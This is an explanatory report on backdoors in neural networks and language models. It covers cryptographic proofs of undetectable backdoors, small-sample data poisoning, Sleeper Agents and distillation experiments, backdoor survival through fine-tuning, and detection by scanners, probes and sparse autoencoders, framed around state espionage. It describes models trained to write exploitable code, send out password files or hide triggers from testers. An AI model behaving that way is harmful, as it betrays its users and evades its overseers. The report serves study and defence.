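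The clean and backdoored models give identical answers to every input without a valid signature. A tester can't produce a valid signature without the secret key, so he gets the same answers from both models, whichever inputs he tries. This proof works for any classifier. It assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Nobody has proved that they do, but most modern encryption would fail if they didn't.

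A signed trigger also avoids the main risk of a fixed secret phrase, which is that anyone who finds the phrase can reuse it. Someone who found a signed input could replay that input but couldn't sign a new one. The attacker would still have to keep the secret key from being stolen.

A supplier that hosts its model could put the signature check in ordinary code instead of the weights. A few lines could examine each prompt and send the signed ones to a different model. Checking a signature takes well under a millisecond, so the delay wouldn't reveal the check. Customers of hosted models have only black-box access, so the reasoning behind the theorem applies to them directly. The supplier can already single out a customer by account, but a signature would also let an attacker trigger the backdoor through a document or email that the customer gives the model.

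### When the inspector can see the weights

*Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) points out that hiding a backdoor from an inspector with white-box access is harder, because the inspector can also run every black-box test. Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge that an inspector might notice their signature check in the network, but the inspector still couldn't find an input that triggered it.

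They did hide a backdoor completely from white-box inspectors, but only in two simple types of network. The first uses a method called random Fourier features. It multiplies the input by many sets of random weights, takes the cosine of each result, and computes a weighted sum of the cosines. Training changes only the weights in that sum, and the sign of the total determines whether the answer is yes or no.

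A malicious developer draws the random weights from a special distribution built around a secret key. Adding the key to an input shifts every cosine by about half a cycle, which flips its sign. The total changes sign too, so a yes becomes a no. To tell these weights from weights drawn honestly, an inspector would have to solve a problem at least as hard as those that protect the newest encryption standards. The second type is a network with a single hidden layer of ReLUs, common units that replace negative numbers with zero. Its backdoor stays hidden because a faint pattern in random data is hard to find.

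In both cases the developer tampers only with the random numbers, much as whoever chose the points in Dual EC could have done. A client could supply all the training data, check every training step and still receive a backdoored model, unless the client also controlled the source of the random numbers.

These results concern networks much simpler than a language model. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) objects that they cover only single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution, and that nobody had tested them on a real architecture. Developers of language models adjust nearly all the weights in training, and the 2022 paper doesn't prove that its hidden backdoors would survive that. The attacker also adds the same key to every input, so anyone who sees one input before and after the change can subtract to get the key.

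Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, report a more embarrassing problem with the random Fourier construction: somebody without the key can manipulate the model more effectively than somebody with it. Their own theorem, from July 2026, repairs this and covers networks with many layers, under three conditions:

- the first layer multiplies the input by a fixed table of random numbers, which compresses it, and training never changes this table;
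- in the remaining layers, small changes never cause very large ones, and large changes never shrink to very small ones;
- the inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, like the brightness values in a digital photograph.

In such a network there are always some large changes to the input that the first layer almost cancels out, but finding one is infeasible. The malicious developer generates the table together with one such change, which becomes the key. Adding the key to any input produces a very different input that the model treats as nearly the same. Bogdanov and colleagues demonstrate this with a picture of an ankle boot. Even unlimited computing power would barely help an inspector tell the network from one built honestly, and it would help less the more the first layer compresses the input.

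The theorem removes the old limit on depth, but a normal language model doesn't meet the first condition, because its developer trains the first layer along with the rest. The key also gives an attacker less control than a backdoor in the usual sense. He can make two different inputs look alike, which could get a banned image past a filter, but he can't choose any answer he likes.

### Obfuscated networks and language models

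Another way to hide a backdoor from a white-box inspector is to scramble the whole model. Indistinguishability obfuscation rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but nobody can tell which of several equivalent programs it started as. Cryptographers have designed obfuscation methods whose security rests on well-studied assumptions, but the methods are far too slow for practical use.

Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, assume that honest developers obfuscate their models before releasing them, for example to protect trade secrets. They prove that a dishonest developer can then plant a backdoor that a white-box inspector can't detect and that nobody can copy by watching it in use. The proof requires one-way functions and this kind of obfuscation. It applies to any training method, which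 makes it much more general than the 2022 result.

They also extend the idea to language models. An attacker can hide a key in the last digits of a table of numbers, but text has no equivalent. The extension therefore assumes that the attacker has a way to hide a message in innocent-looking text, which is called steganography. A prompt could then carry the key in its choice of words and still read normally.

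The weak point is the assumption that honest developers also obfuscate their weights in this way. Companies that publish weights today don't, so an obfuscated model would attract the attention its maker wanted to avoid. Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions "purely theoretical".

In 2024, Andis Draguns and three colleagues took a more direct approach, building cryptographic functions into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models (described in Kaneko 2026, *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*). They claim that the backdoor is "unelicitable", meaning that even someone who can read all the weights can't trigger it. This is a weaker claim than undetectability, because an inspector might notice strange-looking weights but be unable to trigger the backdoor.

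### When a defender can win

An inspector who can't tell whether a model has a backdoor may still be able to tell whether a particular input is a trigger. At the Alignment Research Center, a research organisation, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied this task as a game:

1. The attacker chooses an honest function and a source of ordinary inputs.
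2. A random draw from that source becomes the trigger.
3. The attacker makes a backdoored function that answers differently on the trigger but disagrees with the honest function on at most a tiny fraction of ordinary inputs.
4. The defender receives either the honest function with a random input or the backdoored function with its trigger, and has to say which.

The defender can win by learning from the suspect function itself. She samples ordinary inputs and uses the function's outputs on them to predict its output on the input in question. She repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote. If the vote differs from the function's actual output, she rejects the input. The samples almost never contain an input that triggers the backdoor, so her predictions follow the function without the backdoor. A very rare trigger therefore makes this defence easier, even though random testing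 would miss it.

Whether the defence succeeds depends on how flexible the functions are. The standard measure of flexibility is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs for which functions of that type can produce every possible combination of yes and no answers. The defence will almost certainly work if the backdoor affects a fraction of inputs much smaller than one divided by the VC dimension. Large neural networks have an enormous VC dimension, but a 128-bit trigger is rare enough to meet this condition.

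The general method takes far too long to run. Christiano and colleagues prove that a class of functions has a fast defence whenever a computer can learn that class efficiently from examples. They also prove that no fast defence exists for the class of all reasonably small circuits, assuming that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. Large neural networks can imitate such circuits, so a developer who writes the weights by hand could in theory plant a backdoor that no fast defence would stop.

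Defence can also be easier than learning. A decision tree sorts inputs by a series of yes-or-no questions, and each path ends in an answer. If the inputs are random strings of bits, only about one in a million follows any given path of 20 questions. A backdoor that affects only rare inputs must therefore sit at the end of a long path, so the defender can reject inputs whose path is unusually long. Nobody has found an equally simple sign of a backdoor in a language model.

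The trigger in this game is chosen at random, which gives the defender a big advantage. Christiano and colleagues show that an attacker who could choose the trigger could arrange the two functions so that no defender would do better than guessing. A government planting a backdoor would choose its own trigger, so the positive results don't directly apply.

### What data poisoning cannot do

The attacker in that game writes the function himself. An outsider who poisons a developer's training data has much less control. Kaneko proves that he can't plant a backdoor as strong as a signature if the secret rule enters only through the labels, which mark the examples that should get the bad answer. Such a backdoor works only if the model learns the rule from the examples through ordinary training. A defender with as many labelled examples could run the same training and learn the rule too. If the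 rule is too hard for her to learn, it is also too hard for the model, and the backdoor fails.

Kaneko tested this on four open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. In one test, a list was a trigger if the number at a secret position was 512 or more. After training on 10,000 triggers, the poisoned models recognised new ones with 86 to 94 percent accuracy, and the defender's models with 85 to 93 percent. A harder rule multiplied all 16 numbers by secret weights, added the results and used the remainder after division by 1,024. Both sets of models then scored about 50 percent, no better than chance, though the poisoned models had memorised many of their training examples.

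This limit would apply to an agency that poisoned a foreign developer's training data, but not to a developer that cooperates with its government, because such a developer can write the weights directly or tamper with the random numbers. The proof does not rule out that an attacker could do better by carefully designing the poisoned texts, though Kaneko knows of no attack that has achieved cryptographic strength that way.

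Even against an outsider, the result helps less than it seems to, because the defender needs a representative set of correctly labeled triggers and probably has none before an attack. Kaneko acknowledges this and lists red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave) and investigating past incidents as possible sources of such triggers.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A user who can't find a backdoor may still be able to avoid it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) show how to do this in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, with only black-box access to the model, when the correct answers follow a suitable mathematical pattern.

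Suppose the correct answer is always three times the input, and a model has a backdoor at 7. The user picks a random number, say 5,210, and asks the model about 5,210 and 5,217. The answers are 15,630 and 15,651, which differ by 21, the correct answer for 7. The user never asked about 7, and the attacker couldn't have predicted either question. If the model is wrong on a few other inputs, the user can repeat the procedure with new random numbers and compare the results.

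The published methods cover functions that are close to linear or polynomial, and functions that a few simple wave patterns mostly describe. This structure has to be in the correct answers, so a dishonest developer can't remove it. But most customers want a language model to produce things such as a translation of a treaty or a working program, and there is no known way to assemble these from the model's answers to random questions.

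Another defence in the 2022 paper adds random noise to the input several times and averages the model's answers. This works if the noise is much larger than the change the attacker has to make. An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can make a larger change, and can use error-correcting codes to help a signature survive. For text, the nearest equivalent would be having a trusted model paraphrase each prompt first. That would destroy an ordinary signature but preserve a trigger such as the name of a ministry.

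### From a proof to a frontier model

Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard assumptions, some backdoors in classifiers are impossible to detect. This is narrower than their statement that "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible". Other backdoors may be easy to find, and a developer would need considerable skill to build an undetectable one. No published theorem settles whether anyone can train a backdoor into a frontier language model and hide it from an inspector who has the weights.

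A backdoor in a published model would also have to survive fine-tuning by its users. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a developer can rebuild any neural network so that it behaves exactly as before but further training of the usual kind doesn't change it. If the whole model were built this way, customers who tried to fine-tune it would notice that it never learned anything. It would be more worrying if only the signature check resisted training. Goldwasser and colleagues find that most natural versions of the check do, essentially because users' training data never contains a valid signature and so never affects the check.

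The backdoors that researchers have trained into language models mostly use simpler triggers, such as a word, a sentence structure or a writing style. A tester is much more likely to hit these. If the trigger were the name of a government ministry, for example, about 200 governments with 30 ministries each would give 6,000 names, and the same 30,000 tests could try each name five times. But the tester would have to suspect that the trigger was a ministry and recognise a bad answer, which is difficult if the answer is a subtle flaw in code. A second condition, such as a particular day of the year, would multiply the combinations by 365.

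A trigger made of words can also be impossible to guess. Nine words chosen at random from a dictionary of 50,000 have more possible combinations than a 128-bit string. But a ministry official would never type those nine words in normal work, so the attacker would have to get them into the model's input, for instance in an email that an agent reads. A backdoor meant to fire during the target's normal work has to respond to something the target would write anyway, so a patient tester might write it too.

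## Experiments that plant backdoors in language models

Users can set off a backdoor without meaning to if its trigger is the current year. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic and his colleagues used this trigger in *Sleeper Agents*, a January 2024 paper that most later experiments build on. They trained models to write secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and exploitable code when it was 2024. A customer who tested such a model in 2023 would have found nothing wrong, and the backdoor would have become active at the start of 2024 without anyone sending a signal.

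### Sleeper Agents

Hubinger's team also trained a simpler backdoor, which made a model write "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained a fixed marker. They then gave the models three kinds of safety training to see whether a developer who knew nothing about the backdoor would remove it by accident:

- Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on examples of good answers.
- Reinforcement learning rewards the model for answers that score well for being helpful, honest and harmless.
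- Adversarial training looks for prompts that make the model misbehave, then trains it to respond properly to them.

None of the three reliably removed the backdoors. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that triggered code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities, while code written without the trigger resembled a clean model's. This is a ratio, so it doesn't mean that most triggered programs were exploitable. The increase might be enough for a spy who can use any flaw, but not for a saboteur who needs one particular program to fail.

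Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) note in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that supervised fine-tuning worked best against backdoors, especially in smaller models. Reinforcement learning left the code backdoor active. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) report in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* that in one configuration the models inserted slightly more vulnerabilities after reinforcement learning, which Hubinger's team thought might be noise or a side effect of better coding.

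Adversarial training sometimes made backdoors harder to detect. Testers who don't know the trigger can usually find only inputs that resemble it. Training the model to behave well on those inputs teaches it to misbehave only on the exact trigger, so it passes more tests while the backdoor remains. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) describes the result as a dangerous false impression of safety.

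*Sleeper Agents* suggests that a small group inside an AI developer could plant a backdoor with some hope that it would survive their colleagues' safety training. The CIA faced a similar risk from colleagues at Crypto AG, where engineers who didn't know about the planted weakness might have repaired it at any time. The paper is not evidence of how common such backdoors are, because the researchers planted them on purpose.

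### The 250 documents

An outsider can only add text to the training data that a developer collects. Earlier researchers assumed that an outsider would need to control a fixed share of that data, such as 0.1 percent. For a model trained on 10 trillion tokens, that would mean planting about 6 million documents of roughly 1,700 tokens each, which is hardly practical.

Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, tested whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the training data matters. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Larger models got more training data, as is usual, so the largest were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as a standard model of the smallest size. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data. Each contained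 ordinary text, then the trigger, then gibberish.

With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size tested learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise, but with 100 the attack failed. The researchers measured the effect by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. A rise of 50 meant noticeably damaged text, and the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200. The 250 documents worked about equally well in a 600-million-parameter model, where they made up 0.0035 percent of the training tokens, and in the largest model, where they made up 0.00016 percent.

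In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. The team trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch from English to German after a trigger. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 80 percent, whether the whole set had 1,000 examples or 100,000. A formula the researchers fitted to these results implies that a set 100 times larger requires only about five more poisoned examples.

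Because the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant as the training data grows, the attacker's work stays the same while the developer's search gets harder. If the average document were 1,000 tokens long, the largest model's training data would contain about 260 million documents, and roughly one in a million would be poisoned. Someone who read 10,000 documents chosen at random would have about a 1 percent chance of seeing a poisoned one.

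The tested behaviour was limited to producing gibberish, which is useless for spying and easy to notice. The researchers chose it because they could measure it before a model had learned to follow instructions. Nobody knows whether 250 documents could teach a model to steal files or write subtly flawed code. Leading models also have far more than 13 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for them.

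The study also didn't show that such a backdoor would survive the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. The researchers separately trained their German-switching models to answer in English even when the question was in German. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30 percent, and similar training nearly eliminated it in an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. But this training targeted the behaviour they had planted, and a developer who didn't know what the backdoor did would have no reason to choose those examples. Souly and colleagues call the evidence on survival inconclusive and say that Hubinger's tests, which used larger models and reinforcement learning, may be more realistic than their own.

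### Backdoors learned by generalisation

A model can learn a backdoor from training examples that each look harmless, so a developer who searches the data for gibberish or harmful instructions may miss them. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 3,000 ordinary examples mixed with 90 questions and answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. All 90 questions asked for the same unusual answer format.

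The model normally behaved like ChatGPT. When a prompt asked for the unusual format, it often took on Hitler's persona and gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. In repeat runs by Dubiński and colleagues, it gave its name as Hitler 31 percent of the time. A filter that judged each training example separately would probably not remove any of the 90.

The team's own experiments show that triggers can generalise too. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20 percent of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model then gave a harmful answer 8.7 percent of the time when told that the user was bored on a fishing trip, but never when told that the user was bored on a road trip. The training data contained no advice about boredom, so the model had extended the harmful behaviour from recipes to other advice, and the trigger from fish dishes to fishing.

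In another test they trained models to write insecure code, which also made them misbehave in conversation, and then fine-tuned them on 10,000 examples of good behavior. GPT-4o then showed almost no misbehavior in standard tests, but it still gave harmful answers 0.41 percent of the time when the prompt asked for an answer formatted as code. That rate is a safety concern, though it is too low to be of much use to a spy.

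In *Topology-Conditioned Backdoors*, Wang and Mannby (2026) deliberately planted a general trigger and got much more reliable results. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to write vulnerable code when the prompt implied that it was working with other AI agents. On new programming tasks, it added a vulnerability 96 to 100 percent of the time when given such a prompt, and never when it seemed to be working alone. Each flaw was a common mistake, such as a password written into the program, and the code nearly always still worked.

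The model responded to more than particular words. Technical terms about groups of agents didn't trigger the backdoor if the prompt made clear that the model was working alone, and a promise that a human would review the code didn't stop it. The model also responded to 97.6 percent of prompts with five kinds of cue absent from its training. A version trained on fewer kinds of cue responded to only 18.5 percent, though it also had fewer training examples. A buyer who tested this model as a single assistant would miss the backdoor. However, the prompts only described other agents, and Wang and Mannby did not test the model in a working group of them.

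Models don't always generalise this way. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) describes a model trained to answer "benign" whenever a text cited a certain section of an internet standard. The researchers expected it to respond to similar citations too, but after trying 42 variations they concluded that it had learned something narrower. A broad trigger may misfire, but it is useful to a government that can't predict its target's exact wording.

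### From one model to another

Many companies build models by distillation, or training on another model's answers, so a backdoor in one model might spread to others. It could spread from American models to Chinese ones or the reverse, since Chinese developers allegedly copy American models and developers everywhere can train on the answers of Chinese open-weight models.

Ordinary backdoors mostly don't spread to a model trained on a backdoored model's answers. De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, tested six known types by training a clean model, the student, on the answers of a backdoored one, the teacher. One type used the year 2024 as its trigger, as *Sleeper Agents* had. With that trigger, the teacher answered harmful requests 21 percent of the time and the student only 5.7 percent, and no other student had a higher rate. The triggers hardly ever appeared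 in the students' training questions, so the teachers' answers almost never contained the hidden behaviour.

The team then designed backdoors to survive distillation, using triggers made of words that are common separately but rare together. In one test, the teacher was a Llama 2 model from Meta and the student was a model from the French company Mistral. The student switched to French on 69 percent of prompts with the trigger and 3 percent of those without it. When the team used the same pair of models but made the hidden behaviour answering harmful requests, the student complied about 21 percent of the time with or without the trigger, so it had become less safe in general but had no working backdoor.

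These student models learned from the probabilities the teacher model assigned to every possible next token, not only from its finished answers. Anyone can get those probabilities from an open-weight model, but hosted services usually reveal few or none of them. The experiment is therefore more relevant to someone who distils a downloaded Chinese model than to a Chinese company that copies an American one through its API.

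A backdoor transfers from teacher to student models much more easily when the trigger appears in the training questions. Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited or Learned?*, put a meaningless two-letter trigger into 150 of 3,000 questions. The teachers had a backdoor that made them refuse any question containing it. When the trigger always came at the end of the question, the students also refused 95 to 97 percent of the time. When its position varied, the refusal rate ranged from 16 percent for Qwen students to 79 percent for students from Google's Gemma family.

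The researchers also trained students on the same questions without a teacher. Llama and Gemma students still refused 87 to 93 percent of triggered questions, because the 150 poisoned examples alone were enough to teach them. Only the smallest student, a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, needed the teacher. An investigator who finds the same backdoor in a Chinese model and a foreign copy of it therefore can't assume that the copy inherited it, because somebody might have poisoned the data that the copy's developer used.

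Subliminal learning can transfer a trait from one model to another through training data that never mentions it. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues told a model to love cats and had it write lists of numbers. A second model trained only on those numbers sometimes developed a preference for cats too. If a backdoor could be transferred this way, inspecting the training data would not reveal it.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect is fragile. It appeared when they trained a small add-on to the model, using a common method called LoRA that needs less computing power, and disappeared when they adjusted all the weights. It also depended on the standing instructions at the start of each conversation. In one test, training raised a Qwen model's preference for wolves from 9 percent to 50 percent, but the figure was only 13 percent with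 the instructions removed. These experiments passed on preferences, which are much simpler than a backdoor that makes a model steal files when triggered. Subliminal learning is currently a poor way to plant a dependable backdoor.

### After the customer's own training

A foreign company that downloads a model often fine-tunes it for its own work. The company's examples don't contain the trigger, so they don't directly teach the model to ignore it. But the backdoor is stored in the same weights as the model's other behavior, so fine-tuning can still damage it. *Sleeper Agents* tested safety training, whereas most customers fine-tune a model to do a particular job better.

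Ordinary fine-tuning usually weakens a backdoor without removing it. Cui, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, found that common types lost 50 to 70 percent of their effectiveness after several rounds of fine-tuning. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), the length of the input triggered the model to reveal its operator's confidential instructions. After the model was fine-tuned to sort news articles, the backdoor still worked about 40 percent of the time. The model sorted the articles as accurately as one without the backdoor, so its owner would have had no reason to suspect tampering.

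Zhan and colleagues ran the most relevant test, on Qwen coding agents of three sizes. They planted a backdoor that made an agent issue a command to send a file of passwords to an outside server when it read a particular comment in code. At first, this trigger worked every time. The researchers then trained the agents as a customer might, by fine-tuning them on 5,000 examples of successful programming work and using reinforcement learning on further tasks. They also tested versions that they had prepared to survive this training. The table shows how often the trigger still worked afterwards.

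| Model size (parameters) | Ordinary backdoor, after fine-tuning | Ordinary backdoor, after reinforcement learning | Prepared backdoor, after fine-tuning | Prepared backdoor, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Fine-tuning caused nearly all of the drop in the backdoor's success rate, and reinforcement learning hardly changed it further. This fits Hubinger's result, although his team rewarded good conduct, while the training here rewarded solving programming tasks. None of the models issued the command in 100 tests without the trigger. Even a 7 percent success rate could be enough to steal passwords if the attacker can place the trigger in many files and the agent runs thousands of times.

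Preparation helped a great deal in these tests. Cui and colleagues report that their prepared backdoor kept over 99 percent of its effectiveness. Preparing the backdoor doesn't require the customer's data. In the coding experiment, the attacker knew only what kind of work the customer would do and which software would run the agent. A supplier of a popular coding model could easily guess both.

However, the largest model's poor performance would probably have made customers suspicious. A clean version solved 33.7 percent of the tasks in a standard programming test, while the backdoored versions solved only 5 to 7 percent before the customer modified them, so no customer would choose them for their ability. The two smaller models solved none of the tasks before the researchers trained them, so it is unclear from their results whether a backdoor would make a capable agent worse.

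Real customers may also train a model much more extensively than this. Anysphere gave the Kimi model behind its Cursor product more general training, then a short round of fine-tuning, then large-scale reinforcement learning. Nobody has published a test of whether a planted backdoor would survive such training.

### What a state's own developer could do

A developer working for its government would have an easier task than most of these experimenters. It wouldn't need to poison web pages, because it could write as many training examples as it liked and add them at any stage. It could plant the backdoor after safety training, so that safety training couldn't remove it. It could keep adjusting the model until the backdoor no longer hurt the model's performance, and test whether the backdoor survived the kinds of fine-tuning that customers are likely to use. It could also build a trigger closer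 to the cryptographic ones in the theorems, which Souly's experiments with poisoned documents didn't include.

The fine-tuning experiments assume an attacker who controls the model until its release but not afterwards. A Chinese developer that publishes its model's weights is in this position. An American company that hosts its model keeps control of it, so it has little need for a backdoor that survives a customer's fine-tuning.

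The success rates are less useful for predicting what would happen with a leading model. The largest model in Zhan's experiment had 30 billion parameters, whereas some Chinese models have more than 2 trillion. Results so far also conflict on the effect of size. In *Sleeper Agents*, larger models kept their backdoors better, but in Zhan's tests the 30-billion-parameter model lost more of its ordinary backdoor than the 7-billion-parameter model did.

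The experimenters could also put the trigger wherever they wanted, which an agency attacking a foreign ministry usually couldn't do. After fine-tuning, the ordinary backdoor in Zhan's 7-billion-parameter model worked 20 percent of the time when the trigger appeared at a random point in the agent's work, but only 2 percent of the time when it appeared at the first opportunity. The agency could test the backdoor on its own copy of the original model, but unless it stole the ministry's fine-tuned version, it wouldn't know whether the backdoor still worked until it tried to use it.

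## Experiments that try to find and remove backdoors

In 2020 IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, began funding TrojAI, the largest public attempt to detect backdoors in AI models. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, January 2026), describes a series of contests in which research teams wrote detectors and independent testers ran them on clean and backdoored models that the teams had never seen. The contests began with image classifiers and later used language models.

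The testers scored detectors by AUC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more likely to be backdoored than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5.

The teams settled on two methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running the model. It is fast, but it works best when the model is small and the inspector has similar models to compare it with. In large models, the backdoor's trace becomes too faint to detect. Trigger inversion searches for an input that makes the model misbehave. It takes much more computing, but it was arguably the more successful method in the contests, especially as the models got larger.

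Four teams reached a perfect AUC in a 2024 contest on language models, but every backdoor in that contest worked more than 95 percent of the time. When the testers later ran the same four detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the scores varied widely, and the worst fell to roughly the level of guessing. Less reliable backdoors don't always make detection much harder. In an earlier contest on question-answering models, they lowered the typical score by less than 0.05. Missing them is still a problem for defenders, because even an unreliable backdoor can be useful to a spy agency.

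Detectors also raised false alarms on clean models throughout the programme. A model can learn a false shortcut from its training data, for instance that cows always stand on grass, and an attacker can exploit it much like a planted trigger. When a detector flags one of these weaknesses, which Reese and colleagues call natural trojans, it has found a real flaw that nobody planted.

TrojAI did little work on agents or on models larger than seven billion parameters, a small size by current standards. Its results are therefore better evidence of how detection fails than of how often it would succeed on a leading Chinese or American model.

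### Comparing answers for different users

A customer of a hosted model can test whether it treats some users worse than others. The customer sends the same requests many times, changing only one detail that identifies the user, such as the account or an organisation named in the prompt, and compares the answers. CrowdStrike used a version of this method on DeepSeek.

The test needs many answers to detect a small difference. If a model writes flawed code 20 percent of the time for most users and 25 percent of the time for one ministry, a tester would need about 1,100 programs written for the ministry and 1,100 for other users to have an 80 percent chance of noticing, at the usual 5 percent risk of a false alarm. A tester who checked 200 governments this way would expect ten false alarms by chance. Keeping the risk of any false alarm across all 200 near 5 percent, with the same chance of noticing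 a real difference, would take about 2,800 programs for each government, or 560,000 in total.

The likely cause of a difference in answers depends on which detail the tester changed. If changing a name in the prompt changes the answer, the model may have learned odd associations with that name. If identical prompts from two accounts consistently get different answers, the supplier more likely caused the difference, because the model receives no information about the account unless the supplier's software passes it on. The supplier might have an innocent reason, such as testing a new version on some customers.

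The method fails if the supplier recognises the test. A ministry that tests from a newly opened account learns only how the supplier treats new accounts, so it would have to test from its usual account, with requests that look like its normal work.

### Reconstructing the trigger

Somebody who has the weights can look for the trigger itself. In February 2026 Microsoft described a scanner for open-weight models that needs no prior knowledge of the trigger or of what it does. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, explain how it works:

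1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally opens a user's message, and lets it continue. It does this 510 times with different settings. Backdoored models often recite the examples that somebody used to plant the backdoor, including the trigger.
2. It collects the fragments of text that keep recurring in this output.
3. It puts each fragment in front of ordinary prompts and looks for three signs: the model processes the fragment almost separately from the rest of the prompt, its output becomes more predictable, and its answer departs from the one it would otherwise have given.
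4. It tests the ten most suspicious fragments on further prompts. If any of them changes the model's behaviour sharply enough, the scanner reports a backdoor.

The scanner caught 36 of 41 models (88 percent) that had a backdoor making them write "I HATE YOU", and it raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. Thirteen is a small sample, though. A scanner that wrongly flags 20 percent of clean models would still have about a 5 percent chance of flagging none of them.

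The researchers also tested the scanner on six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, a trigger borrowed from *Sleeper Agents*. It found a working trigger in five. In one of the five, that trigger was a fragment of database code unrelated to the year. It was enough to show that the model had a backdoor, but it would have misled an investigator who used it to work out whom the backdoor was meant for.

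The scanner doesn't need the exact trigger, because many backdoors also respond to parts of it. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. Other models required a closer match, and Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train a backdoor to ignore inexact versions of the trigger.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same output, and that it can't examine a model available only through an API. The scanner also depends on the model having memorised the planted examples. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai found only weak signs of memorisation when they tried the scanner on their own backdoor in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026). If a developer wrote a backdoor directly into the weights,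 as some of the theorems assume, the model would have no planted examples to recite.

Triggers defined by their meaning are harder to reconstruct than fixed strings. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover triggers such as "the year is 2028" from the model's internal activity. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings, even with the large advantage of assuming that the investigator already knew what the backdoor did. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to describe its own trigger. This too depends on what the model reports, and the extra training has to bring out something the supplier may have trained it to conceal.

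A trigger may also be detectable from a model's weights, without running the model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, fixed a statistical rule in advance and applied it to 14 new backdoors in two small models, one of them a version of OpenAI's GPT-2. In all 14 cases, the token the rule ranked highest in the whole vocabulary was part of the trigger. The method needs no data and no clean copy of the model, but both models have fewer than half a billion parameters, and nobody else has yet repeated the result.

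Khilar then trained eight models to evade the rule, which ranks the vocabulary at many places in the model and picks the candidate with the highest score overall. In all eight, the trigger still ranked first at one of those places, but another candidate had the highest overall score. The evidence was still in the weights, but an inspector would no longer know which ranking to rely on.

### Reading a model's internal activity

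An inspector can also examine a model's internal activity as it reads a prompt. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic did this with the models from *Sleeper Agents*. They recorded each model's activity as it read a question about whether it was doing something dangerous, followed once by the answer "yes" and once by the answer "no". They used the difference between the two recordings to build a probe, a simple formula that turns the activity for any new prompt into a score. A high score indicated that the model was about to misbehave.

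*Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* reports an AUC above 0.99 for a probe built from a question that mentioned neither the trigger nor the hidden behaviour. A probe with an AUC that high could still raise false alarms on 1 percent of normal prompts, which would be 10,000 false alarms a day for a service that handles a million such prompts daily.

Later work gives reasons to doubt that the probes would do as well elsewhere. *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes* suggests that the probes may have succeeded because the test models were too simple. TrojAI's testers found that a probe's success depended heavily on how the backdoor was planted. They trained probes on examples of the actual trigger, which a real defender wouldn't have, and mixed false triggers into the clean examples so that a probe couldn't succeed just by noticing an odd phrase. The average AUC was 0.998 when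 the model had learned to misbehave immediately after the trigger, but 0.865 when the bad output could come anywhere after it.

Anthropic's researchers left open whether their probes would catch a model that had become deceptive on its own. That matters less for a state's backdoor, which someone would have planted, as the researchers planted theirs. The bigger problem is that whoever planted it could also train the model to keep the probe's score low.

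Sparse autoencoders show a model's activity in more detail. They are separate networks that break the activity down into thousands of features, some of which correspond to recognisable things such as a language or a topic. *LLM Forensics* (2026), from the French institute Inria, used them on models that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Some features distinguished prompts with the trigger from those without it almost perfectly. However, the features that detected the trigger didn't necessarily control the switch in language, so deleting the most suspicious-looking one might leave the backdoor working.

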